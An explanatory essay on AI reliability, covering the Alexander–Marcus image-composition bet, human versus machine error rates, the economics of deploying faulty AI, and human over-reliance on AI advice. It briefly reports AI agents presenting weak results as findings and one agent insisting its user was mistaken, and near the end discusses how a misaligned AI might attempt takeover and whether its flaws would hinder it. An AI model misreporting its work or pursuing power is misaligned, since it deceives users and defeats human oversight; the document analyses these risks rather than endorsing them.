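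Three months later, Alexander wrote in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had passed three prompts. The prompts used robots in place of people because Imagen would not draw humans. Surge AI asked ten raters to check the images, and only the cat clearly passed. The raters split evenly on whether one llama had a bell on its tail, and none thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer. Alexander withdrew his claim.

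Marcus (2022) also objected, in *Did GoogleAI Just Snooker One of Silicon Valley's Sharpest Minds?*, that five prompts were far too few, that Alexander had tried several generators and announced the best result, and that he had not checked whether Imagen failed at things DALL-E 2 could do. A better test, Winoground, already existed, with 1,600 items that involve matching pictures to captions such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". People scored about 90%, while the AI models its makers tried did little better than chance. Vitor answered that a bet like his was meant only to make two people's intuitions testable and stop them changing the criteria afterwards, not to settle the science.

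Progress was slower than Alexander had announced but faster than Vitor expected. According to Surge AI, DALL-E 3 could pass two of the prompts by January 2024, with nine good images out of ten for the cat prompt but only two for the farmer. Late that year, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave Google's Imagen 3 four passes and Alexander gave it three, so the result still depended on the judge. On the agreed date GPT-4o passed all five prompts on the first try, and the writer Gwern, the agreed judge, ruled that Alexander had won. Vitor conceded, but complained that Alexander had adjusted the terms and twice announced victory without consulting him. Alexander apologised in *Open Thread 390*.

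In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. He asked GPT-4o for a picture of five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. He pointed out that the prompts in the bet had been public for three years, and that developers can train a model on any specific problem they know about.

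Training on the published prompts cannot be the whole explanation. Alexander replied that GPT-4o also succeeded on new prompts of about the same difficulty, and one of Marcus's own experiments supports this. GPT-4o correctly drew a nightclub scene in which a scientist held up a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it. But it failed at a more crowded scene of Alexander's, in which a fox in lipstick held a basketball and read a newspaper while a raven on his shoulder held a key. It seems to fail when a prompt has too many details to track at once. Alexander compares this to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once, though he admits that he can't prove it and that the model can access the prompt throughout. Marcus predicts that failures of compositionality will still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

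### What a list of corrected mistakes can show

Alexander's record is good evidence that if a critic publishes a short, simple question that the best model fails, some model will probably get it right within a few years. It doesn't show that the failures will run out. If a critic found 15 failures each year and developers fixed all 15 by the next, the record would look the same whether 20 or 20 million failures remained to be found.

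Marcus's evidence is also incomplete. He can always look for new failures, and he chooses where to look. Finding one shows that the model is imperfect, which Alexander never denied. It would be more informative to know how long the search took and how strange the question had to be. In 2020 counting trophies was enough to make GPT-2 fail, while in 2025 it took a cast of five odd characters to make GPT-4o fail, though Marcus found half a dozen such cases in less than an hour. By these measures, the models had improved a good deal, but it was still easy to make them fail.

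The psychologist Steven Pinker defended moving on to new examples. He saw them as scientific tests of whether people use language the way GPT-3 does, and scientists are supposed to invent sharper tests as they learn more. That is a good answer to the charge of moving the goalposts when the question is how minds work. It helps less with forecasting what AI will be able to do, because a forecast needs a fixed target.

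### Fresh questions for recent models

In a test fair to both sides, they would agree on a category of questions and how to mark the answers before anyone ran a model. The category might be questions about household objects that most ten-year-olds can answer. Someone else would write the questions, keep them secret and draw a random sample without first checking which ones the models fail. Old models, new models and some people would then answer every question several times. About 400 questions for each model would usually be enough to detect a ten-point rise from a score near 50%. Detecting a five-point rise, like the one Davis and Marcus measured, would take about 1,600.

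Some recent tests partly support this view. *BrainBench* (2026) put commonsense questions to eight models, ten times each. A typical question is about a customer who has to return a rental car to an agency across the street, where a careless answer is to walk. GPT-4o got about 40% right, the GPT-5.4 models 70% to 74%, and the Claude models 74% to 80%. Every model was given all the questions, so the comparison doesn't have the flaw Davis found in Alexander's. A gain that large across a category is hard to attribute to developers patching a few famous examples. But the newer models still got at least a fifth of the answers wrong.

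Progress looks slower on questions that researchers chose for being hard. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 1,145 requests with a hidden impossibility, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or paying with a photograph of banknotes. The score is the share of requests in which the model spots the problem and declines to go ahead. Claude Opus rose from 44.5% in version 4.6 to 54.8% in version 4.7, the highest score, and GPT rose from 41.2% in version 5.4 to 45.5% in version 5.5. DeepSeek fell from 23.8% for R1 to 14.4% for the newer V4-Pro.

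These scores don't measure how often the models fail in ordinary use, because the team kept only requests that a strong model had already failed on. Google DeepMind's exam of elementary skills has a milder form of the same bias. Wu and colleagues also found that models could often state the relevant fact when asked about it without the distracting task, so in those cases they had the knowledge but failed to use it. Adding a few instructions to the prompt prevented many of the errors.

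A model can answer the same question correctly or incorrectly depending on its instructions, so a critic and an admirer can both find true examples from the same model. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. When its only instructions were a short reasoning template, the model correctly chose to drive in all 100 trials. When the same template was inside longer instructions of the kind found in commercial products, it chose to drive in six of 20 trials with one version and none of 20 with another.

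*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) examines conversations instead of trick questions, and reports that the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10% with newer models. But the test of the newer models used single exchanges, which leave little room for the errors that build up over a long conversation. Giving users more than they had asked for also became more common, as did outright malfunctions. The paper suggests that malfunctions may be increasing because people now expect more of AI and ask it for harder things.

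## The view that replacing people requires human reliability

An employer who wants AI to work alone has to consider how many failures remain, however quickly they are becoming rarer. People who hold the third view accept that AI is very capable, but they think it cannot replace workers until it fails about as rarely as the workers do. They also think that people in many jobs fail far less often than anyone notices.

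### How rarely people fail

A 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, *Humans are very reliable agents*, tried to explain why language and image models had advanced so fast while self-driving cars were still not widely used, 13 years after Google began work on them. It argued that researchers judge models by their average performance, while a self-driving car has to match a human driver's worst-case performance.

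The United States has about one road death per 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal error in ten billion decisions, or ten nines of reliability. The post does the same for other activities:

| Activity | Observed or estimated rate | Assumption | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | One death per 100 million miles | 100 decisions per mile | 99.99999999% |
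| Commercial flying | A handful of fatal crashes in 40 million flights | 100 chances to crash per flight | 99.9999999% |
| Cosmetic surgery | One death per 300,000 operations | 200 chances to kill per operation | 99.999998% |
| Serving at McDonald's without racist abuse | One news story a year, with 70 million customers a day | One incident in ten reaches the news | 99.99999996% |

The post prints one nine too many in its percentages for driving and flying. They are corrected here, and the error does not affect the post's conclusion. The post also cites text-generation models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that reached 99.997%. That is about 30 failures per million, or 300,000 times the driver's failure rate.

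The number of nines depends heavily on the guessed number of decisions per mile. With one decision per mile, the same driver would have eight nines, and with 1,000 she would have eleven. Only the deaths per mile are measured, and that is the rate an automated car has to match. Its maker would need about 300 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the car matched it.

### Objections to the estimate

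Readers of the post pointed out that drivers correct most of their wrong decisions with later ones. One recalled reading that pilots make an error about every six minutes. If so, they make 20 errors in a two-hour flight and 800 million in a year of commercial flying, and catch nearly all of them in time. People are therefore much less reliable at single decisions than the post implies, and much better at noticing that something has gone wrong. A machine with a fairly high error rate could match their safety record if it were equally good at recovering.

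Other readers gave some of the credit to engineers, who spent a century designing roads and cars around human error. One said that drivers in tests steered more precisely with a joystick than with a wheel but crashed more often, because a joystick makes it easy to swerve by accident. Surgery was also much deadlier before surgeons improved their tools and procedures. Another reader replied that this makes no difference to an employer, because even if people are reliable only with such procedures, they are still the safer choice if AI can't use them.

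That is true of workplaces as they are, but companies can redesign the work around the machine's errors. The post describes an AI system for McDonald's drive-throughs whose developers did not let the language model generate any text. People approved every line of dialogue in advance.

The weakest part of the estimate is its comparison of driving deaths with ordinary mistakes by machine learning models. On MNIST, a standard test of reading handwritten digits, the best models get about 99.9% right, and some of the 10,000 test images are ambiguous or wrongly labelled. A fair comparison would count every time a driver misjudges what she sees, and by that measure people might well do worse than machines. Drivers avoid disaster partly by slowing down when they don't understand what is ahead. One reader thought a digit reader could similarly reach six or seven nines if it answered "I don't know"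 to the most confusing 0.2% of images. Another doubted that this would work on harder tasks without a lot of engineering for each one.

The post also leaves out deliberate harm, such as gun suicides and pilots who crash on purpose, on the grounds that these resemble an AI with the wrong goals more than an AI that makes mistakes.

After these objections, the claim that people are hundreds of thousands of times more reliable than AI has little support. The objections don't refute the more modest claim that in some jobs people very rarely cause disasters, and that an average test score cannot show whether a machine would do as well. The post's examples also come from jobs in which people are unusually dependable. The volunteers who misread one clock in nine would be much easier to match.

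### Whether each nine costs the same

According to the post, each additional nine typically takes another "unit of engineering effort". Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, made the same claim in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called progress a "march of nines" and said, "Every single nine is the same amount of work." If a product needs five nines, a demonstration that works 90% of the time takes only a fifth of the work, even though it may look nearly finished. In about 2014, Karpathy took a ride in a Waymo car that he remembers as perfect, and he thought then that self-driving was very close.

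His evidence is his own experience. He thinks Tesla gained two or three nines in about five years. That comes to roughly two years per nine, but he didn't say whether he was counting failures per mile, per trip or per decision. An average over five years also cannot show whether the last nine took more work than the one before.

Research suggests that each further nine takes more computing power than the last. *AI's Reliability Gap*, a June 2026 essay that defends the third view, cites findings that scores on standard tests follow an S-shaped curve as computing power grows exponentially. Near the top of such a curve, the failure rate is roughly proportional to *C*^(−*a*), where *C* is the computing power and *a* is a constant. Each further nine therefore requires multiplying *C* by 10^(1/*a*). If that factor were ten, three more nines would take a thousand times the computing power.

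Karpathy's rule could still be right that each nine takes about the same number of years, even if it is wrong about money. The essay estimates that effective computing power, which also counts improvements in algorithms, has grown about tenfold a year since 2022. While that growth continues, nines can arrive at a steady pace even though each one multiplies the cost. Progress would slow if investors or power companies could not keep up. All this assumes that the curve holds at very low failure rates, which few tests are large or accurate enough to measure.

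Patel also questioned whether driving is a good guide to other work. He suggested that self-driving teams had spent much of their time on basic perception and common sense, which newer models already have. Introducing AI to a new profession might then be like introducing a working self-driving car to a new city. Karpathy was unconvinced, because language models still have many gaps, but he agreed that software is far easier to change and copy than anything physical. He also thought that errors in important software could be as harmful as crashes, for instance by exposing the personal data of millions of people. A program that writes code all day would soon have as many chances to make such an error as a human programmer has in a career.

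### Brooks's argument from driving to general intelligence

The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *AGI Has Been Delayed* (2019), used self-driving cars to estimate the earliest that AGI could arrive. He argued that driving needs only some human abilities and an AGI would have them all, so AGI cannot arrive before a car that drives as well as a person. Chris Urmson, who had led Google's self-driving project, expected such cars to join the roads over "30 to 50 years", so Brooks concluded that AGI would take at least that long. He thought it would take far longer, and was using the year 2300 in his talks.

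When a reader offered him a ride in a Tesla on autopilot, Brooks replied that average performance does not include the rare cases, and that these were delaying self-driving cars. He was right to be sceptical about dates. Elon Musk had promised a million Teslas capable of driving themselves by 2020, and Brooks predicted that Tesla would have no driverless taxis by the end of that year. In October 2025, according to Patel, Tesla's newly launched robotaxis still had an employee on board.

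Urmson's figure does not support the conclusion, however. Another reader quoted interviews in which Urmson expected small deployments within five years, followed by a gradual spread over the next 30 to 50. Brooks answered that the early cars would work only in limited areas, where they could stop whenever they were confused, and that cars able to go anywhere were still decades away. But much of the time in Urmson's estimate was for building and selling the cars, and how long that takes does not show when a machine will first be able to drive one.

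The argument also depends on a definition of AGI that includes driving. Machines can acquire human abilities in a different order from people, and AI was proving new theorems before it could drive everywhere. One possible reason, noted by Patel, is that a car has to react almost instantly and so may have to rely on a small model, while an AI doing office work can usually take its time. A machine could therefore do most intellectual work and still be a poor driver. Brooks would be right not to call it AGI under his definition, but it could still replace office workers.

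### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect change to take decades

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the Princeton researchers behind the four-part definition of reliability, treat reliability as one barrier among several. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity, which took decades to transform the economy. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products and deciding to adopt them. Each stage can only move so fast, so a better model does not immediately change how a hospital or a bank works. They also expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of people's work.

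In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to a machine-learning conference, Narayanan (2026) describes reliability as a limit separate from capability and cites his group's finding that reliability has risen much more slowly than capability. He says an AI agent can, for now, have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work, and running without supervision. An aircraft's autopilot does high-stakes work with little supervision, but it is built for one purpose. A general-purpose agent can sort holiday photographs unsupervised, but somebody has to check its work if it prescribes drugs.

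Narayanan's other barriers are the difficulty of connecting AI to existing systems, professional knowledge that nobody has written down, and regulation. He says companies will not remove these barriers in a laboratory and expects them to fall gradually over a couple of decades. This is convincing for regulation but less so for reliability, which a new model or training method could improve in months. If that happened, he would lose one of his main reasons for expecting slow change, though the others would remain.

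Narayanan's examples show that capable AI does not always eliminate jobs, but they don't show that unreliability is the reason. About a decade ago, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would soon be obsolete, and their numbers have since grown. Narayanan attributes this partly to cheaper scans increasing demand. In software, he estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of the job, and the rest includes finding out what customers need and taking responsibility for the result. A perfectly reliable coding agent would still leave much of that other work to people.

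Vincent Carchidi argues in *Making Machine Learning Safe for the World* (2026) that machine learning's economic impact will stay sharply limited until it can guarantee its performance where failures would injure people or damage the environment. At a minimum, he wants accurate outputs and the same output every time for the same input. This standard is stricter than human reliability, since surgeons and pilots offer no such guarantee. His argument also cannot explain slow change in most offices, where mistakes rarely injure anyone.

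### Tasks with and without a clear test of success

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November, when they announced a new research organisation. They chart views of AI by how seriously people take its potential to transform society and how seriously they take the obstacles. They criticise AI executives for ignoring the obstacles and defenders of existing institutions for treating them as permanent. Even if AI finds new drugs quickly, for example, clinical trials will still take years, and they want to know whether trials could safely become faster. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect the speed of human and organisational change to determine how fast AI transforms society.

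They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence is an experiment reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). It gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, six days for each, and $3,000 to spend on the model. The agents did all the engineering without help. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the results as they would a conference submission, and gave them two and one out of six, both clear rejections.

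The agents tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and left more than half the money unspent. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they added caveats instead of changing course. A second model, tested on one of the questions, had nearly all the same problems. But two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them and may have favoured their own approach. The experiment was also run only once, so it can't show whether any gap it found is growing.

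Other evidence suggests that the division is less clear. Owen and Bye (2026) report in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that the best agents achieved only 15% of the improvement from a training technique that people had invented and the models had never seen. A computer can measure that improvement, so the hard part was apparently coming up with the idea rather than checking it. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes OpenAI's figures for its own research. Agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, including 79% of those that involved monitoring training runs. They completed only 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models, although such code is relatively easy to test.

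### What this view predicts

If unreliability is what holds AI back, test scores could rise for years with little effect on the number of people in a job, and that number could then drop quickly once AI became dependable enough to work alone. Patel speculated that wages might follow a similar path. When AI does 99% of a job, he suggested, the people who do the last 1% become very valuable because the work can't be finished without them, and their wages collapse when AI can do that part too. Karpathy did not think this was happening in radiology. None of the other three positions implies this long delay and sudden fall. Marcus expects present methods to stall, Alexander gives no reason for a long delay once models stop failing tests, and people who think faulty AI will be used anyway expect it to spread well before it is as reliable as the people it competes with.

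The view also predicts that the order in which companies automate jobs will depend on the pattern of errors as well as on average scores. *AI's Reliability Gap* reports that GPT-5.5 Pro answered 78% of a set of tax questions correctly on one try, but 29% on all five tries, as would be expected if its errors were random and it had the same 78% chance on every question. On a test of customer service at a bank, GPT-5.5 completed 37% of the tasks on one try and 21% on all four tries, when random failures would have given 2%. Because its failures recur on the same tasks much more consistently, the bank might be able to automate part of the work sooner, despite the lower average.

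Karpathy expects call centres to be among the first workplaces to change, because the calls are short and similar. Even there, he predicts that AI will do 80% of the work and people will do the other 20%, with each person supervising about five AI systems. He also expects some companies to replace their staff too early and rehire them within a year or two. Marcus's view also predicts rehiring, so rehiring would not distinguish the two views. A clearer test would be whether companies replace people with AI that makes more costly mistakes than those people did, and keep using it. If that became common, replacing people would not require human reliability.

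Self-driving cars may show whether reliability is enough to replace people. Kapoor and colleagues say the cars are already safer than human drivers but still face resistance, which supports their claim that institutions slow the adoption of even dependable machines. Karpathy's explanation in 2025 was that the cars were still too expensive and depended on remote staff. He said of these workers, "we've moved them to somewhere where you can't see them", though he admitted he did not know the details of Waymo's operation.

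## The view that faulty but useful systems will be used anyway

A company that doesn't trust AI to replace its staff may still make money by using it. People who hold the fourth view expect companies to use AI this way long before anyone makes machine learning reliable. They argue that buyers compare a system with whatever they would use otherwise, rather than with a perfect one. Many mistakes do little harm or are easy to undo, and someone can check the output where a mistake would be serious. A developer that holds back its product until it is flawless also risks losing customers to a rival that releases sooner. Software companies have sold buggy but useful programs for decades.

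Some people who expect advanced AI to be used despite its faults are unhappy about the prospect. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that the "competitive pressure to deploy does not vanish simply because verification is hard". In the paper's model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of checking the result stays high because it takes people's time. AI caught on first in chat, pictures and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. As agents take on longer work, more tasks become cheap to automate but too expensive to check. The three economists expect that using AI unchecked on such tasks will become "privately rational", meaning that it benefits the company even if it harms others. This prediction comes from a theoretical model, not from data on what companies do.

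Adam Gleave, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, made a similar prediction about researchers in an interview with the research group AI Impacts (*Conversation with Adam Gleave*, 2019). He did not expect them to prioritize safety and reliability without "really strong external or commercial pressures". But he also thought many valuable applications would require solving some of the problems, so the market would force part of the work.

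A computational physicist who blogs as titotal imagines a foolish AGI in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle* (2024). "Bob-em" is a computer copy of Bob, a bricklayer who drinks, gambles and believes that the earth is flat. Bob-em counts as AGI because he can attempt any task about as well as a rather dim person. He needs no food, sleep or rent, and his owners can copy him as often as they like. "Just one Bob-em could massively transform the economy," titotal writes. The example shows that a general intelligence can be foolish, but not that employers would accept less than human reliability, because Bob-em lays bricks as dependably as Bob did.

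Even Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt that unreliable AI can replace people, accept much of this argument. In a 2024 passage quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog, they say that advertising, fraud detection and weather forecasting all use machine learning successfully without perfect accuracy, because it only has to beat the existing methods. They add that people expect a consumer product to do the same thing every time, like ordinary software. They therefore disagree with the fourth view about how many uses resemble weather forecasting.

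Managers seem willing to invest in systems they don't trust. *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story in April 2025, described that year's agents as "in practice unreliable" but predicted that many companies would find uses for them anyway. In December, Fortune (2025) reported a survey of more than 600 technology leaders by Harvard Business Review and Workato, a company that sells software for connecting business systems. Only 6% fully trusted agents to run essential processes from end to end, but 86% said their companies would invest more in agents over the next two years. Workato has a commercial interest in that result, and companies that plan to invest may not end up with working systems.

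### When a faulty system is worth using

The buyer's side of the argument fits into a short formula. Suppose a task is worth *V* when the system gets it right, after the cost of running the system, and a failure costs *L*. If the system fails with probability *q*, the expected gain from each task is

(1 − *q*)*V* − *qL*.

Suppose a system fails 5% of the time at a task worth $50 when done right. If each failure costs $200, the expected gain per task is 0.95 × $50 − 0.05 × $200, or $37.50. If each failure costs $5,000, the expected loss is $202.50. The buyer breaks even when the failure rate *q* equals *V*/(*V* + *L*), where *V* is the value of a success and *L* is the cost of a failure. The buyer can therefore tolerate a failure rate of 20% when failures cost $200, but only about 1% when they cost $5,000.

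A check can make the expensive case profitable. If it costs *c* and catches a share *d* of the failures, the expected gain becomes

(1 − *q*)*V* − *q*(1 − *d*)*L* − *c*,

provided that the check never rejects a right answer and that a failure costs nothing more once someone has caught it. A $5 check that catches nine failures in ten lets through only 0.5% of tasks as undetected failures. Their expected cost falls from $250 to $25 a task, which turns the loss of $202.50 into a gain of $17.50. The system itself is no more reliable than before.

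The buyer also has to compare this gain with the gain from hiring a person. Suppose a person charges $20 for the task and gets it wrong once in a thousand times. If a failure costs $200, the company gains $29.75 a task by hiring the person and $37.50 by using the AI, so it chooses the AI even though the AI fails 50 times as often. If a failure costs $5,000, the company gains $24.95 with the person and only $17.50 with the AI and its check. A company could therefore behave as the fourth view predicts in a department where failures cost less and as the third view predicts in one where they cost more.

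### Brooker's division of uses

Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, classifies the uses of agents in much the same way in *It's time to be right*, based on a talk from April 2026. His two scales are how often defects occur and how serious they are, which correspond to *q* and *L*. He then asks who would use an agent in each case:

| | Serious defects | Minor defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Frequent defects** | Almost nobody, apart from a few true believers | People whose work can be sloppy, such as summaries of unimportant emails or programs for a single use |
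| **Rare defects** | Experts who can review and repair the work | Everybody |

Only experts can fix the rare but serious defects, because repairing a program often takes much more understanding than building it did. An amateur can get an agent to write a payment system but won't be able to repair it when it fails.

Brooker assumes that people will use sloppy agents because sloppy work is often good enough. But he also thinks that defects will limit the market for agents more than lack of capability will. The formula supports him where failures are expensive. In the $5,000 example, doubling the value of a right answer improves the result by $47.50 a task, while halving the failure rate improves it by $126.25. His employer, Amazon, sells tools for making agents more dependable, so the conclusion is convenient for it. The conclusion still limits the fourth view, because faulty systems may be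 widely used for unimportant work without being used for the work that pays best.

Brooker counts only the defects that reach the user, so a model that often writes bad proofs can still have a low defect rate if a proof checker rejects the bad proofs. Where no such checker exists, the user has to spot the errors. Brooker's agent took five tries to draw a well-known statistical curve, and after each wrong attempt it insisted that he was mistaken about the shape.

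### Costs to outsiders and rare disasters

The formula predicts what a buyer will do, not whether the buyer should do it. Suppose a failure does $5,000 of damage, but the company pays only $200 of it and its customers bear the rest. The company expects to gain $37.50 from each task, while the company and its customers together expect to lose $202.50. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and Catalini and colleagues regard this one as the main market failure of the coming AI economy. They want liability laws that make companies pay for the damage, which would turn the $37.50 gain into a loss without any change in the technology. Whether companies use faulty AI therefore depends on courts and legislators as well as engineers.

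Rare disasters are harder to deal with because the company may not know it is running the risk. Suppose the system from the $200 example also has one chance in 100,000, on each task, of causing $10 million of damage. That adds $100 to the expected cost and turns the gain of $37.50 into a loss of $62.50. But a company that ran 10,000 tasks would have about a 90% chance of never seeing the disaster, and in that case it would record a profit of around $375,000. Even a company that knew about the risk might not care much if it owned only $1 million, because bankruptcy would limit its loss to that amount and its owners would still expect to gain $27.50 a task.

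For some uses, weighing the harm from failures against the benefits is objectionable. M. L. Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, accepts generative AI for translation, brainstorming and office work, but argues in *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* that governments should forbid it to control or guide any weapon until researchers can model and predict hallucinations. Under such a ban, reliability would have to come before use, but only because governments required it. An army that expected to gain from a faulty weapon would have the same reasons to use it as any other buyer of a faulty system.

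### When people stop checking

The $5 check in the example breaks even only if it catches at least 83% of the failures. Experiments suggest that people who review AI answers often catch far fewer.

In *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), 1,372 people worked on puzzles adapted from a test in which the first answer that comes to mind tends to be wrong. They could consult a chatbot that had hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly. In an experiment with 359 of the participants, those who consulted the chatbot followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. They therefore caught about one error in five. A reviewer who caught errors at that rate would turn the $17.50 gain into a loss of about $157. Access to the chatbot also made people more confident,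 even when its advice was wrong, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Shaw told Wharton Executive Education (2026) that part of the problem is that AI "carries few markers of doubt".

Professionals who could lose their jobs might be more careful than volunteers solving puzzles, who have little at stake. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) tested whether paying people for accuracy helps. In five experiments, people with access to AI advice that was usually wrong almost stopped admitting ignorance, and without a reward they were right only about a third as often as people without AI. Participants paid for accuracy consulted the AI less and gave more right answers, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI.

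Better displays may not help much either. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment from November, the AI was right in 75% of trials. With one version of the display, people accepted 67.8% of the right advice and overrode 43.8% of the wrong advice. With another, they accepted 77.4% of the right advice but overrode only 35.4% of the wrong advice. The display changed how much people trusted the AI, but it did not make them better at telling good advice from bad. Across all the versions, about two-thirds of the answers they overrode were correct. The formula leaves out these mistaken rejections because it is based on the assumption that a check never rejects a right answer.

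Human checking can probably work better than these experiments suggest. Reviewers can run a program or look up a reference, which is easier than judging a puzzle by thought alone. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites earlier research in which explanations stopped people from blindly accepting bad advice only when the explanations made checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting. Hiding the AI's answer may also help. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw the model's suggestions adopted 61% of the wrong ones, and people who adopted them were right less often than people who rejected them. People who instead answered smaller parts of the question, without seeing the model's answers, did not show the same pattern. A company could also insert known errors into the work and count how many its reviewers find, which would at least let it measure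 *d*.

However, an AI that fails only 5% of the time gives reviewers less practice at finding errors than the chatbots in these experiments did. Catalini and colleagues add that experts learn their trade by doing routine work, so a company that automates that work may eventually have nobody able to check it. They also warn against having one AI check another, since both may miss the same errors. If two independent reviewers each miss one error in ten, only one in a hundred gets past both, but if they miss the same errors, one in ten still gets through.

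### Whether flaws make AI less dangerous

If companies build very capable AI without making it reliable, its faults might also limit the harm it can do. Many AI safety researchers fear that an advanced AI with the wrong goals could seize power from humanity. In *The bullseye framework* (2023), titotal argues that the AI's own flaws would hinder the attempt. All complex programs have bugs and all people have mental flaws, so AGI will probably be flawed too. Developers will remove the flaws that make an AI worse at its job, but they have less reason to look for others. The chess champion Bobby Fischer believed absurd conspiracy theories, and his chess did not suffer. titotal therefore expects AGI to be "especially flawed when doing things it was not originally meant to do", such as conquering the planet. It could try to correct its own errors, but it would have to use the same faulty reasoning.

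Flawed AIs might also attack too soon and alert people to the danger. titotal simulated 1,000 hostile AIs, each of which estimated how many years it needed to prepare before attacking. The right answer was ten, and their guesses averaged ten with a standard deviation of two years. The first attack came from the most overconfident AI, usually after about four years. titotal presents this as an illustration rather than a forecast, and the result depends heavily on the AIs making independent mistakes. A thousand copies of one model might all make nearly the same guess. With only three independent AIs, the first attack had a decent chance of coming on time.

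Critics doubt that seizing power is so far from what companies train AI to do. Companies want systems that can plan strategy, persuade people, write and attack software, and run large organisations, and a takeover would need the same skills. In the discussion of titotal's earlier post, *The first AGI will be a buggy mess*, one reader argued that the first version able to do much would already be debugged enough to be a threat. Another expected an AI to know what it was bad at and avoid plans that depended on it. titotal replied that no training data exist for "running a secret globe-spanning conspiracy", so the AI would have to take chances at some point and would make mistakes, but conceded that an AI trained in a great many fields would be much more likely to succeed than one built for a single purpose.

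That concession matters more now than when titotal made it, because companies have since built general-purpose agents that prove theorems, write software and do office work. The comparison with a chess champion fits these agents poorly. titotal may still be right that a takeover would require skills nobody has trained, but the number of such skills is shrinking. titotal also uses "bug" for everything from a crash to a false belief, as another reader objected. Safety researchers worry about AI because it will have bugs, and a wrong goal is one kind of bug, so flaws make an AI safer only if they damage its plans more than its goals.

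*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence about which kind of flaw is more common. The researchers gave models the same question at least 30 times and divided their errors into bias, which stays the same from one attempt to the next, as when a model keeps choosing the same wrong answer, and variance, which changes. Variance as a share of total error, which they call "error-incoherence", rose on science questions, programming tasks and safety tests as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. The researchers expect future AI to cause "industrial accidents" more often than it consistently pursues a bad goal.

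This supports titotal up to a point, since a takeover would presumably need a long series of consistent actions. But error-incoherence is the share of total error that comes from variance, so it can rise while a model improves. If squared bias falls from 0.30 to 0.05 and variance from 0.10 to 0.05, total error drops from 0.40 to 0.10, but error-incoherence rises from 25% to 50%. Larger models also became more consistent on easy questions. Combining several attempts made the models more consistent too, and a capable AI could do that for itself. The models tested were from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini. An industrial accident can also be a catastrophe if the AI is running something dangerous.

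The remaining hope is that people will learn from the early failures. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, gave this as his main reason for optimism in an interview that Asya Bergal quotes in *Takeaways from safety by default interviews*. He expected AI to fail in small ways before it failed in ways that could kill everyone, and said that "presumably we will learn from that and not just hack around it". *Preparing for a warning shot* also describes early warnings as more likely than safety researchers used to assume, partly because AI's abilities are uneven.

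Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, are much less hopeful in *Will there be warning shots?* (2025). They argue that an AI able to kill everyone would not make clumsy mistakes, so any warning would have to come from a weaker AI, and companies might respond to it by saying that the world needs smarter AI. They contrast AI companies with NASA, which traced the likely causes of the fire that killed the Apollo 1 crew and redesigned the spacecraft. They say that when a model misbehaves, its developer trains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding the cause.

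Buyers have little reason to demand more than that. In the $5,000 example, training that cut the failure rate from 5% to 0.5% would turn a loss of $202.50 into a gain of $24.75, even if nobody understood the remaining failures. *Humans are very reliable agents* ends with a similar worry, that commercial engineering may produce AIs that "appear safe, and almost always are safe" but fail catastrophically in conditions nobody anticipated.

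## How society came to accept bugs in ordinary software

In the 1960s, many programmers feared that unreliable software would hold computing back. A bug is a fault in a program's code or design that makes the program behave in unintended ways. Large programs had more bugs than anyone could find. In October 1968, more than fifty specialists from eleven countries discussed the problem at a NATO conference in Garmisch, Germany. *Software Engineering* (Naur and Randell, 1969) records the discussion largely in the speakers' own words.

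E. E. David and A. G. Fraser found the "seemingly unavoidable fallibility of large software" alarming, because a single malfunction could kill hundreds of people. Ascher Opler expected errors to increase exponentially as systems grew. IBM had spent at least 5,000 person-years on OS/360, the operating system for its main range of computers, and Alan Perlis still found it disappointing. Some attendees spoke of a "software crisis".

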